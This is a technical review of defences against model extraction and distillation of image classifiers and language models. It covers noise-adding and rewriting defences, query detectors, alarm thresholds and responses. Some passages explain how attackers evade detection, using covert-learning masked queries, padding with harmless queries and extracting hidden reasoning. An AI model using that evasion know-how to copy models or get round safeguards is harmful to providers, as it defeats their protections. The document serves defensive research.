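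When fitted to each model, Caliber's curve hit its accuracy targets with an average relative error of 1.1% on image classifiers and 1.4% on language models answering multiple-choice questions. The provider needs the logits and about 2,000 labelled examples, but not the weights, the architecture or the training data. Adding the noise doesn't require a query log either.

The protection is less impressive. In one test, the victim was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model answering questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The surrogates were smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on its scores for 12,042 questions. At the strongest setting, the victim's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 53.1%.

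| Surrogate's size | Before copying | Trained on clean scores | Trained on noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 59.0% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 67.8% | 62.9% |

The noise removed the whole benefit of copying for the two larger surrogates, but it left the victim with only 53.1% accuracy. Customers could get 64.2% by downloading the 3-billion-parameter model instead. A milder setting kept the victim at 68.2%, but the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models then gained almost as much from the noisy scores as from clean ones.

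The image tests gave the same result. At the 75% setting, the CIFAR-100 classifier was 47.2% accurate, while three surrogates trained on its noisy answers, with one query per image, were 49.3% to 51.5% accurate. Wang and colleagues intend Caliber for accounts that a detector has already flagged, and these losses in accuracy are a good reason not to apply it at full strength to everyone.

Caliber also works only on answers that are lists of scores. For language models that return logits, *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes transforming the logits with a learned matrix to remove information useful for distillation. Neither method applies directly to an API that returns only text.

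### Serving a different model with MISLEADER

MISLEADER replaces the original classifier with three new ones, trained to be accurate but hard to copy, instead of altering the original's answers. Cheng and colleagues designed it because other defences assume that attackers send out-of-distribution queries, which an attacker with good data may not do.

The provider trains each replacement against a simulated attacker. In every round:

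1. The provider makes altered copies of its training images by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring them.
2. The simulated attacker trains a surrogate to match the replacement's answers on the altered images.
3. The provider updates the replacement to match the original model on the normal images and to differ from the surrogate on the altered ones.

The third step reduces the loss

L(f(x), d(x)) − λ · L(s(x̃), d(x̃))

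where f is the original model, d the replacement, s the simulated surrogate, x a normal image and x̃ an altered one. The function L measures how far two sets of predictions differ, and λ sets how much weight the provider gives to frustrating the attacker. The three replacements have different architectures, and the API returns the average of their probabilities. Cheng and colleagues found that a surrogate copied a single replacement best when the two had the same architecture, so mixing several designs leaves the attacker without a perfect match.

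The table shows the results for one surrogate architecture in the data-free attacks, and for Knockoff Nets, which sends natural images.

| Dataset and attack | Surrogate, no defence | Surrogate, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, data-free with scores | 87.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, data-free with labels only | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets | 85.4% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100, data-free with scores | 58.7% | 15.3% |
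| CIFAR-100, data-free with labels only | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Knockoff Nets | 53.0% | 28.8% |

Accuracy for customers on the standard test images rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100, probably because an average of three models makes fewer mistakes than one. Simple random changes to the probabilities were a much weaker defense in the same tests. They lowered the CIFAR-10 surrogate's accuracy only from 87.4% to 84.3% when the attacker used scores, and from 84.7% to 84.0% when it used labels.

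These are by far the best results for any defence in this group. However, the defence was weakest against the label-only attack, so an attacker can recover much of the lost accuracy by discarding the scores. The ensemble also still labels about 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so an attacker with enough of these images can train on its labels. The protection presumably comes from answers to images that differ from the training data. If so, MISLEADER still depends on attackers and customers sending different inputs, even though it does not try to detect the difference. Customers who send odd crops or black-and-white photographs may also get worse answers than the standard test suggests.

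MISLEADER needs more access than any other defence for classifiers in this section. The provider must have the training data and the original model's predictions, and must be free to replace that model with others. The defence then runs three networks for every query. It is stateless but not model-independent, so a gateway or reseller could not use it.

### Rewriting what a language model says

An attacker can train a copy of a language model on the text of its answers. The provider can hide the probabilities, but it can't reduce an essay to a label, as it could with a classifier's output. Three recent defences instead try to produce text that reads well but is poor training material. They differ greatly in the access they need.

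| Defence | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Rewriting | A language model rewrites each finished answer | The text and a model to rewrite it |
| DOGe | A retrained output layer chooses different words | The victim's weights and control of training |
| Antidistillation sampling | A calculation shifts the choice of each word | The victim's next-word probabilities and a proxy model's gradients |

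*Trace Rewriting* gives the finished answer to a language model, with instructions, optimised in advance, for rewriting it to make it less useful to a student. A gateway that sees only text could use this method. However, the rewriting model needs the complete answer before it can start, so the gateway could no longer stream the victim's answer to users, and its operator would pay to generate every answer twice.

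*DOGe* (2025) is aimed at attackers who copy the victim model's text and never see its logits. It retrains only the victim's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training objective favors correct answers and predictions that differ from those of a stand-in student. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole model, but the provider must own the weights or have permission to change them.

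*Antidistillation sampling* leaves the victim's weights alone and changes how it picks each token. The provider chooses a smaller *proxy model* to represent the attacker's surrogate, and works out in which direction g the proxy's weights would have to move to make it worse at a set of sample tasks. This direction is the gradient of the proxy's loss. For each possible next token w, the harm of training on it is approximately

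Δ(w) = [log q(w; θ + εg) − log q(w; θ)] / ε

where q is the proxy's probability for the token, θ its weights and ε a small step. If a token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse, then teaching a student to produce that token should push the student in the same bad direction. The victim then samples each token in proportion to

exp(log p(w)/τ + λ · Δ(w))

where p is the victim's own probability, τ the usual temperature setting and λ the strength of the defence.

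Suppose the victim is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, τ is 1 and λ is 0.1. If Δ is 0 for the first and 5 for the second, the second token's weight grows from 0.4 to 0.66, and its chance of being chosen rises from 40% to 52%. Both tokens were plausible, so a reader may not notice the change. The provider has to run the proxy alongside the victim for every token, and both models must split text into tokens the same way.

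### How the three defences did in one benchmark

The lifecycle benchmark by Liu and colleagues tested all three defences against SeqKD and QEDKS, the attacks from its query-detection tests, and a third attack, SODA. SODA starts from the SeqKD surrogate, has it answer each query, and trains it to prefer the victim's answer to its own. The table shows how each defence changed the surrogate's average accuracy on six public tests, in percentage points.

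| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | −0.83 | −1.07 | −0.34 |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | −3.51 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| SODA | 57.68% | +0.58 | −0.20 | −0.59 |

Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had an effect clearly large enough to matter. It lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 3.5 points and made its wording much less similar to the victim's. The same defence hardly affected SeqKD, and the SODA surrogate scored slightly higher with it than without it. Trace Rewriting lowered accuracy for all three surrogates, but by less than one point each. DOGe's largest effect was about one point, and it did not lower the QEDKS surrogate's accuracy.

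Most of the other differences could be chance. Given the size of the six tests, each average has a standard error of roughly half a point, and retraining the same surrogate with a different random seed would add more variation. Trace Rewriting's results are all in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging, but three small losses are weak evidence.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how each attack uses the victim's answers. The training settings may also explain part of it. QEDKS trained for two passes through its data at ten times SeqKD's learning rate, so its surrogate changed far more. SODA's learning rate was even lower than SeqKD's, and bad answers can't do much harm to a surrogate that barely learns from them.

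The benchmark may also have given the defences little to prevent. In separate tests with Llama models, the SeqKD surrogate scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. If a hundred times as many clean answers barely changed its accuracy, slightly worse answers probably would not change it much either. A fairer test would use an attack that keeps improving with more data. It would also report the altered answers' scores, because the benchmark measures the surrogates and not what customers would lose.

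### Paraphrases, wrong answers and hidden reasoning

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, did measure both sides. The study tested nine versions of four simpler defences, all of which a provider can apply to finished text:

- *Paraphrasing.* A second model rewrites the answer but tries to keep its meaning.
- *Poisoning.* The API replaces a random share of the answers with plausible wrong ones.
- *Reasoning removal.* The API deletes the working and returns only the result.
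- *Truncation.* The API cuts off every answer after a fixed number of tokens.

The victim was Qwen3-14B, and the surrogate was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 answers to questions about maths, programming and general topics. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each defence. The customers' figures are the accuracy of the victim's own answers after the defence, calculated from the proportional losses that Jiang reports.

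| Defence | Surrogate, maths | Customers, maths | Surrogate, code | Customers, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% | 91.5% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrasing, strongest | 69.4% | 72.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Poisoning, 30% of answers | 66.6% | 60.0% | 93.9% | 97.6% |
| Reasoning removal | 31.4% | 12.6% | 93.9% | 91.5% |
| Truncation at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% | 93.3% | 98.8% |

Paraphrasing damaged code that customers would have to run, but had no effect on the surrogate. Jiang concludes from these tests that a change that preserves an answer's correctness and meaning also preserves its value for training. Trace Rewriting would have to be an exception to work, and its effects in the benchmark were too small to show whether it is.

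Poisoning was an even worse defence on maths. It cut the service's accuracy for customers by 18 points and the surrogate's by about one, which left the surrogate more accurate than the service. It also lowered the surrogate's score for general conversation from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but this meant giving customers wrong answers 30% of the time, which no provider could accept.

The variation in the surrogate's code scores means little. The test has 164 problems, so the whole range in the table, from 90.2% to 93.9%, amounts to six problems.

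Removing the reasoning was the only defence with a large effect. It cut the surrogate's maths score by more than half, to a level that Jiang describes as below its score before any copying. Training on bare answers apparently teaches the surrogate to skip the working that it needs. Coding performance was unaffected, perhaps because a program already spells out its solution and leaves little reasoning to hide.

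The drop in accuracy for customers, from 78.4% to 12.6%, is harder to interpret. If the API deletes the working after the model has solved the problem, the final answer should be as accurate as before. The drop suggests that the deletion step damaged many of the answers, or that the victim had to answer without working through the problem. A provider that lets the model reason, hides the reasoning and returns the answer intact should lose far less accuracy. But if the surrogate in this test learned from damaged answers, its own fall to 31.4% may also overstate the protection.

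Other features of the study probably favour the attacker or the defender, and their net effect is hard to estimate. The victim and surrogate belong to the same model family, which may make copying easier. The attacker sent each question once and trained on the answers without checking them. A more careful attacker could use a solver to discard wrong maths answers, or have the surrogate write its own reasoning and keep only the attempts that reach the victim's result.

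Hiding the reasoning is still the most promising of these options for a provider without logs or access to the model's internals, because many customers want only the result. It suits a service that returns a diagnosis code or a completed form better than one that teaches algebra, where customers pay for the working. A gateway can cut the reasoning from the text, provided it can reliably detect where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

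## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing a response

Weakening every answer makes the service worse for every customer. An operator with a detector can weaken just the answers to flagged queries, but this helps only if many of those queries are hostile. When attacks are rare, most flagged queries can be ordinary even if the detector did well in a published test.

### Why most flagged queries are ordinary

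Suppose an image classifier receives 10,000 queries, 100 of them from an extraction attack. The operator scores each query with SAME, which combines how badly a network reconstructs the image with how much two models disagree about it. Xie and colleagues found that the threshold that caught 95% of Knockoff Nets queries on CIFAR-10 also flagged 43.98% of ordinary queries. At those rates, the operator would flag 95 attack queries and about 4,354 ordinary ones, so only about 2% of the flagged queries would come from the attack. On MNIST, where the false positive rate was 1.30%, the operator would flag about 129 ordinary queries, and 42% of the flagged queries would come from the attack.

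In general, if a fraction π of the queries is hostile, T is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the fraction of flags that are right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The table shows this fraction for a detector that catches 95% of hostile queries. The last row uses the 0.1% limit that Anthropic claims for its own safeguards, according to The Straits Times, but the 95% detection rate in that row is an assumption.

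| False positive rate | 10% of queries hostile | 1% hostile | 0.1% hostile | 0.01% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.98% (SAME, CIFAR-10) | 19% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1.30% (SAME, MNIST) | 89% | 42% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 49% | 9% |

The MNIST figure may be optimistic. In a separate test with 1% hostile queries, SAME flagged 3.90% of ordinary digits, so only about 20% of its flags would be right.

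Intrusion-detection researchers call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned about it in 2000, but according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They traced the problem to the base rate, but still preferred extra false alarms, which human analysts could sift, to missed attacks. That is reasonable when a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time, but if an extraction detector refuses queries automatically, its false alarms block customers' legitimate queries.

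### Choosing a threshold

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) measures the cost of a detector as the expense of running it plus the damage from attacks it misses. The operator of an extraction detector should also count the harm to honest customers.

Let B be the benefit of stopping one hostile query and C the harm of flagging one ordinary query. Lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate by ΔT and the false positive rate by ΔF. It is worthwhile only if

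π · ΔT · B > (1 − π) · ΔF · C

In the CIFAR-10 test with 1% hostile queries, raising SAME's detection rate from 90% to 95% increased its false positive rate from 46.62% to 61.20%. Among 10,000 queries, the operator would catch five more hostile ones and flag about 1,443 more ordinary ones. This would be justified only if stopping a hostile query prevented at least about 289 times the harm caused by a false flag. On MNIST, the same increase in detection rate would add about 17 false flags for each extra hostile query caught.

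Blocking one query usually does little, because an attacker needs thousands of answers and can replace a refused query with another. If blocked queries are free and the remaining answers are equally useful, a detector that catches a fraction T of the attacker's queries forces the attacker to send 1/(1 − T) times as many to collect the same amount of data. Catching half only doubles the number needed, while catching 95% multiplies it by 20. A detector that reaches 95% only by flagging a large share of customers is therefore a poor basis for refusing queries.

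An operator rarely knows π, B or C well enough to calculate the best threshold. It is easier to start from the number of false alarms the service can tolerate:

1. Decide how many ordinary queries a day the planned response may affect.
2. Divide by the number of ordinary queries a day to get the target false positive rate.
3. Score a sample of ordinary traffic and set the threshold at the matching percentile. For a target of 0.1%, this is the 99.9th.
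4. Check the rate on traffic from a later period.
5. Add simulated attacks and measure how many the detector catches at that threshold. If it catches too few, choose a milder response that allows more false alarms, or don't use the detector.

Low false-alarm rates take a lot of data to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent tests, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To confirm a rate below 0.1%, a per-query detector would need 3,000 ordinary queries without a false alarm. A window test would need 3,000 windows, or 4.5 million queries at 1,500 per window.

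A second detector can reduce false alarms by checking only what the first one flags. Suppose the first catches 98% of attacks and flags 2% of ordinary queries, and the second confirms 97% of those attacks and 5% of those false alarms. Together they catch 95% of attacks and flag 0.1% of ordinary queries. The benefit would be much smaller if both detectors made the same mistakes. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. It targets attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, which should be easier to recognise than extraction through everyday questions.

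### How many alarms a window test raises

A service with 10 million queries a day fills about 6,667 windows of 1,500 queries each. At the 0.3% false positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured for their MMD detector, it would get about 20 false alarms a day. Each alarm would flag a whole window but not identify an account.

That rate comes from only about six false alarms in 2,100 windows. Even if those windows were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 0.6%, or about 7 to 41 false alarms a day.

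Probably fewer than 5% of ordinary windows trigger an alarm, although the detector's 95th-percentile threshold might suggest that rate. At 5%, the service would get 333 of these alarms a day. The rate is probably lower because each window's score is an average over 20 reference batches, which cuts its random variation almost in half. This puts the threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.64. On a normal curve, about 0.1% of scores would exceed it, but MMD scores have a longer upper tail, so 0.3% is plausible.

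A lower percentile catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. In tests on five of the 14 attack-service pairs, lowering it from the 95th to the 90th raised detection at a 5% attacker share from 74.4% to 83.6%. It also raised the false positive rate from 0.0% to 1.6%, which would mean about 107 false alarms a day on this service.

The daily number of alarms can also help reveal an attack. If false alarms were independent and averaged 20 a day, the count would usually fall between 11 and 29. Suppose an attack makes up 5% of the queries in each of 67 windows, or 1% of the day's total. Liu and colleagues measured a 59% detection rate at a 5% share, so the attack would add about 39 alarms and nearly triple the count. The operator can notice this by keeping only a running count. Real false alarms tend to cluster when ordinary traffic changes, though, so the operator should base the normal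 range on the service's own past counts.

### Responses to a flagged query

The less harm a response does to an honest customer, the more false alarms an operator can accept.

| Response | What a false alarm costs an honest customer | What it does to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | The whole answer | Removes the answer but reveals the block |
| Return a coarser answer | Scores, reasoning or other detail | Weakens the training data if the attack needs that detail |
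| Delay the answer | Time | Little, if the attacker sends many queries at once |
| Demand a computation | Time and processing power | Adds a computing cost to each query |
| Start short-term logging | Some privacy | Nothing at first, but may later expose linked accounts |

*Refusal* needs a very low false positive rate. Anthropic's filter against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) gives a rough idea of what rate a provider will accept. According to BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI*, the first version refused too many harmless questions. A revised version, published in early 2025, blocked 95% of jailbreaks and refused only 0.38% more harmless prompts than an unprotected model.

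Charging for refused queries makes repeated attempts expensive, but honest customers also pay when a false alarm blocks their query. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic has charged for some refused queries since 24 September 2026, and only where it estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1%.

*Coarser answers* let the customer continue working. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a live example. The API returns the model's reasoning in an encrypted block, which the customer sends back with the next message. Attackers could edit the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt and print that reasoning. On newer models, the API checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools still match the ones that produced the block. If they don't, it returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the block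 and continues.

This check looks for an exact match, so it has no threshold to set, but it still affects honest developers who shorten old messages or change tools during a session. Dropping the block lets their request through, though it can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. For several models, Anthropic applied the rule only to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse. An operator can also limit a statistical detector to new accounts, where the higher share of attackers makes a larger share of its flags correct. This requires knowing when an account opened, but not the customer's past queries.

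Attackers may notice either response. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers check answer quality for signs of countermeasures and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them.

*Delay* is a weak response because attackers seldom need any single answer quickly, while a person using a chatbot notices a five-second wait. With the same delay, an attacker who keeps 1,000 queries open at once can still collect 200 answers a second.

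*Proof of work* requires the sender's computer to solve a puzzle before the API answers. A typical puzzle is to find a number that, when hashed with the query, gives a result starting with a set number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but the server can check the solution with one calculation. Some versions set the difficulty from the user's history, but the operator can instead set it from the current query's score, which requires no query log.

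A puzzle that customers will tolerate may cost an attacker too little to stop them. Suppose the puzzle takes ten seconds on one processor core, and the attacker rents cores at five cents an hour. Solving it for 100,000 queries would take about 278 core-hours and cost about $14. An attacker with specialised hardware could pay even less, while customers on old phones might have to wait much longer than ten seconds.

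### SAME with refusal and proof of work

Xie and colleagues tested SAME with two of these responses. In one test, the API refused queries with high scores, and in the other, every user had to complete a proof of work whose difficulty depended on the score. They measured how many queries succeeded and how long answers took, for both ordinary and attack queries.

SAME reportedly disrupted attack queries heavily while affecting ordinary queries the least, but the results appear only in a chart. Its false positive rates suggest that refusing flagged queries would do little harm to customers on MNIST but a great deal on CIFAR-10. Proof of work would harm the CIFAR-10 customers less, because they would still get an answer after a wait.

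The two measures also don't measure the quality of the surrogate. An attacker who loses most answers may still train a good surrogate on the rest, especially if the most natural and useful queries get through. A better test would be to train a surrogate on the remaining answers and compare its accuracy with that of one trained without the defence.

### Acting without identities

A stateless system can refuse a query as it arrives but cannot ban the sender, because enforcing a ban requires the operator to record the account and check later queries against that record.

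Banning an account after a single flag would also be unfair. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per query, a customer who sends 100 ordinary queries a day has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag each day. At 1.30%, the chance is 73%. To ban only accounts with repeated flags, the operator must count flags for each account, which means keeping a small query log.

Even an operator that can identify accounts may gain little from banning them. According to Anthropic, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as they were banned.

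A window alarm is even harder to act on than a flagged query. If attackers send 5% of a window's 1,500 queries, a correct alarm still covers 1,425 ordinary ones. The model has usually answered the queries by the time the test finishes, so any response affects only later traffic. The operator still has several options that do not require knowing who sent the queries.

An alarm suggests that attacks are more common than usual, so the operator can lower the threshold of a per-query detector until the alarms stop. This somewhat raises the false positive rate, but a larger share of queries is now hostile. For example, if the hostile share rises from 1% to 10%, the share of correct flags from a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1.30% false positive rate rises from 42% to 89%. The operator could also return coarser answers on the affected endpoint for a few minutes.

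The operator can respond more selectively by finding out which queries caused the alarm. For each query, the operator subtracts its average similarity to the reference set from its average similarity to the window. Statisticians call the result the *witness function*, and it is high for types of query that are unusually common in the window.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 between attack queries, 0.40 between ordinary queries and 0.20 between the two types, and attacks make up 10% of the window. If a query's score is its average similarity to the window minus its average similarity to ordinary queries, an attack query scores 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 and an ordinary one scores 0.38 − 0.40 = −0.02. The operator could then apply a milder restriction only to new queries that resemble the high-scoring ones. In real traffic, scores would vary much more, and queries from honest customers would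 also score highly if many of them suddenly began asking similar things, so the operator should read some of the queries before restricting them.

An alarm can also start *short-term logging*, if customers' contracts allow it. The operator has to keep the logging periods short, because with 20 false alarms a day, recording for an hour after each one could cover most of the day. Recording only the next ten windows would take about two minutes per alarm and cover about 3% of daily traffic. This could reveal a few very active accounts, but Alibaba's accounts averaged only 26 queries a day over its spring campaign, so most would not appear even once in two minutes.

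Customers also need a way to challenge a decision. Liu and colleagues recommend human review before enforcement and a clear appeals process. With a per-query detector, the customer can resubmit the refused query and the operator can score it again if the operator has kept the same version of the detector. A window alarm is much harder to review because the operator cannot recreate it after deleting the other queries in the window.

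### Signs that the threshold is wrong

A threshold that worked during calibration can fail as traffic changes. Several signs should prompt an operator to check it:

- *Alarms rise after a product launch.* The cause may be drift in ordinary traffic or an attack that started at the same time, so the operator should read a sample of the new queries.
- *Complaints come from one group of users.* A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for a minority. If 5% of queries are in a language that the calibration sample barely covered, and the detector flags 20% of them, they add only one percentage point to the overall rate. The operator can count flags by language or endpoint without recording who sent the queries.
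- *The detector raises no alarms in a planted test.* One missed window proves little, because the MMD detector missed about 41% of windows with a 5% attacker share. If it performed equally well on the operator's service, it would miss ten independent planted windows in a row only about once in 7,000 tries.
- *Alarms stop altogether.* A service that expects 20 false alarms a day should not go a day without any. The threshold may be too high, or the detector may have stopped receiving traffic.

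A planted test should imitate current attacks as well as the ones used to design the detector. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an automated test in which simulated attackers adapted their attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning. The attackers' average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. An operator without a query log can run similar tests with its own queries, but it should label those queries to keep them out of the benign reference set.

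## Testing the defence against attackers who adapt

Planting copies of known attacks tests a defence against attackers who ignore it. An adaptive attacker chooses queries with the defence in mind. No set of tests can cover every adaptive attacker, so a proof that some detector stops them all would be valuable. For one simple kind of model, there are strong theoretical reasons to think that no such detector exists. Those reasons are much weaker for neural networks, so their operators have to measure what an adaptive attacker gains and gives up.

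### When no detector can work

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) studies *observational defences*, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. These clearly include PRADA and the MMD detector, but not defences that change every answer, such as MISLEADER.

An observational defence should have two properties:

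- *Completeness.* Ordinary clients can use the model freely.
- *Soundness.* The defence catches clients who try to copy the model and stops them from succeeding.

A defence with both properties would force attackers to send queries much like those of ordinary clients. An attacker could then copy the model only if it could be learned from ordinary queries and their answers. The paper uses this argument to prove security for models that are hard to learn from random examples.

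Its main result, however, is that if a decision tree of polynomial size can compute the model, no efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness can be sound, unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of checks on the input, such as whether a loan applicant owns a home. "Polynomial size" means the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input features, and "efficient" puts the same kind of limit on the defence's computing time.

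The assumption concerns a problem called *learning parity with noise* (LPN). Someone chooses a secret string of n bits. A solver sees many random strings and, for each one, a bit that shows whether the string and the secret both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. Simple algebra soon reveals the secret if all these bits are correct, but nobody knows an efficient method if a fraction of them are wrong at random. The theorem uses the subexponential version of the assumption, under which any solution takes at least about 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c above zero.

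### Why the attack looks like ordinary traffic

The proof builds on an idea from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021). A covert learner copies a function by querying it, while an observer who sees every query and answer learns no more than random examples would reveal.

The simplest case is a parity function f, which reports whether a certain set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. The learner wants f(q) but does not send q. It sends q ⊕ m, where m is a mask and ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit, with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. If LPN is hard, the masked query looks like a random string to any efficient observer. Parity functions also satisfy

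f(q ⊕ m) = f(q) ⊕ f(m)

The learner makes the mask m from random examples whose answers it already has, so it can usually work out f(m) and remove it from the API's answer. Suppose the query q is 1000 and m is 0110. The API receives 1110 and returns 1. If the learner knows that f(0110) is 1, it can conclude that f(1000) is 0.

Decision trees are harder to copy this way because noise in the masks spoils many individual answers. The learner combines many answers to find small groups of input bits that predict the output, then builds an approximate copy from those groups.

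Suppose an efficient defence serves ordinary clients, who in this setting send uniformly random inputs. If it stopped covert learners noticeably more often than ordinary clients, it would distinguish masked queries from random ones, and someone could use it to break learning parity with noise (LPN). So if LPN is hard, the defence must serve covert learners too.

Query logs do not change this, because the observer in the proof already has a complete record of queries and answers. Keeping the defence secret does not help either, since the attack works without knowledge of the defence. An operator could still catch the attacker through evidence outside the queries, such as payment details.

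Canetti and Karchmer also consider an observer who can alter the answers. In most of their constructions, the learner has some trusted examples and mixes disguised checks in with its real queries. The observer cannot tell the two apart, so it cannot corrupt the real answers and leave the checks intact. The learner either gets a good copy or notices the tampering and gives up. A provider could therefore stop this learner from getting a good copy, but only by altering answers that it cannot distinguish from those it gives ordinary clients.

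### What the theorem says about neural networks

In the theorem, ordinary clients send uniformly random inputs, but real customers don't send random pixels to an image classifier or random strings to a chatbot. A provider could refuse such inputs without losing customers, and the attack in the proof would then fail.

The 2023 paper extends covert learning to some inputs whose features are independent but not uniform, but only for models that depend on a logarithmic number of features, which would mean about ten out of 1,000. Features of real data are rarely independent, because neighbouring pixels and neighbouring words are closely related. Later work has taken covert learning in other directions. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) spreads the queries over several servers and hides them from any group that doesn't include every server. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand,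 Caro and colleagues, 2025) deals with quantum data.

The theorem also covers only models that a fairly small decision tree can compute, which probably excludes large image and language models. A polynomial limit doesn't show how many queries an attack needs in practice. The closest real case is a service such as automated loan approval, where a tree may work from a few dozen yes/no facts about each applicant.

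None of this makes neural networks safer. The route to provable security required a model that is hard to learn from random examples, but developers routinely train neural networks on examples drawn from ordinary data. Even if a perfect detector forced attackers to behave exactly like customers, they could still collect the victim model's answers to realistic questions, which make a good training set. The practical threat is therefore an attacker with realistic data, who can avoid detection without cryptography.

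### Attackers who already have the right data

*Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes a defence for decision trees that records queries and tracks how many fall close to the tree's decision boundaries. In its experiment, the attacker adapted by adding 40 harmless queries for each one that extracted information. An attacker who knew only 10% of the data still could not extract the whole tree. Attackers who knew more had a better chance, because their harmless queries looked more like normal use.

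Cheng and colleagues objected, when they proposed MISLEADER, that an attacker may hold in-distribution data. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) agree that no defence can stop such an attacker without making answers worse for customers, but they argue that the attacker has little to gain. Someone who already has in-distribution inputs gets only labels from the victim model, and labels may be cheap to buy elsewhere.

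The attackers in this test had a random part of the victim's own training data, without its labels. One victim classified CIFAR-10 images, and the other, trained on the MNLI dataset, judged whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the accuracy of each surrogate.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 10% of the training data | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Surrogate, 50% of the training data | 92.1% | 81.9% |
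| Victim | 95.5% | 83.6% |

Surrogates trained on the correct labels did about as well as those trained on the victim's answers. Full probabilities added at most about 4 points over labels, and only when the attacker had little data. For attackers who already held half the data, extra queries from other sources raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on MNLI.

Attackers without such data have to send far more queries, partly because they don't know which inputs matter. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose only boundary is a straight line through the origin. An attacker needs at least two queries to copy it. If the provider adds two unrelated boundaries in regions that customers never use, an attacker who cannot tell which regions matter needs at least six queries. With four added boundaries, that attacker needs at least ten.

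They then built a version of this for real classifiers. When the victim's confidence in a prediction was low, the API returned plausible but false scores. Attackers who relied on out-of-distribution queries lost most of the benefit, and some did worse than if they had used only their own data. The effect was weaker for MNLI attacks that used Wikipedia sentences, which resemble the task's normal input. The researchers present this as a benchmark for attacks, not a defence. It separates what an attack method achieves from what the attacker's data would have achieved anyway.

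### How much a stolen label is worth

The economic part of the reply depends on the prices of labelling and queries. Shafran and colleagues estimated that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images through Google's or Amazon's labelling services would cost $2,000 to $2,400. A data-free attack that takes 20 million queries would cost less than $2,400 only if each query cost less than $0.00012.

For an attacker who holds 3,000 images, they put the break-even price at $0.80 per query. That figure is too high because it compares the attack with the cost of labelling all 60,000 images. The attacker could instead pay people to label the same 3,000 for $120, at Amazon's price of 4 cents each. If the API charged a tenth of a cent per query, theft would cost $3 and save $117, which is hardly enough to justify the risk.

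CIFAR-10 is an easy case for this argument because anyone can label its images. A specialist's label for a retina scan costs much more, and the scans are hard to obtain. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that medical data is different because most of the cost is in collecting it. Their experiments also measure only accuracy. An attacker who wants high agreement with the victim needs a surrogate that reproduces the victim's mistakes, and it won't learn those from correct labels obtained elsewhere.

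The argument is much weaker for language models, which Shafran and colleagues tested only as classifiers. A chatbot returns a whole worked solution, program or essay. Suppose a specialist earning $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to write a good answer, while the API charges two cents for one. Ten thousand answers would cost $150,000 from specialists and $200 from the API. Realistic prompts are easy to find in public collections, but an attacker with in-distribution prompts still lacks the answers, which are the expensive part of the training set.

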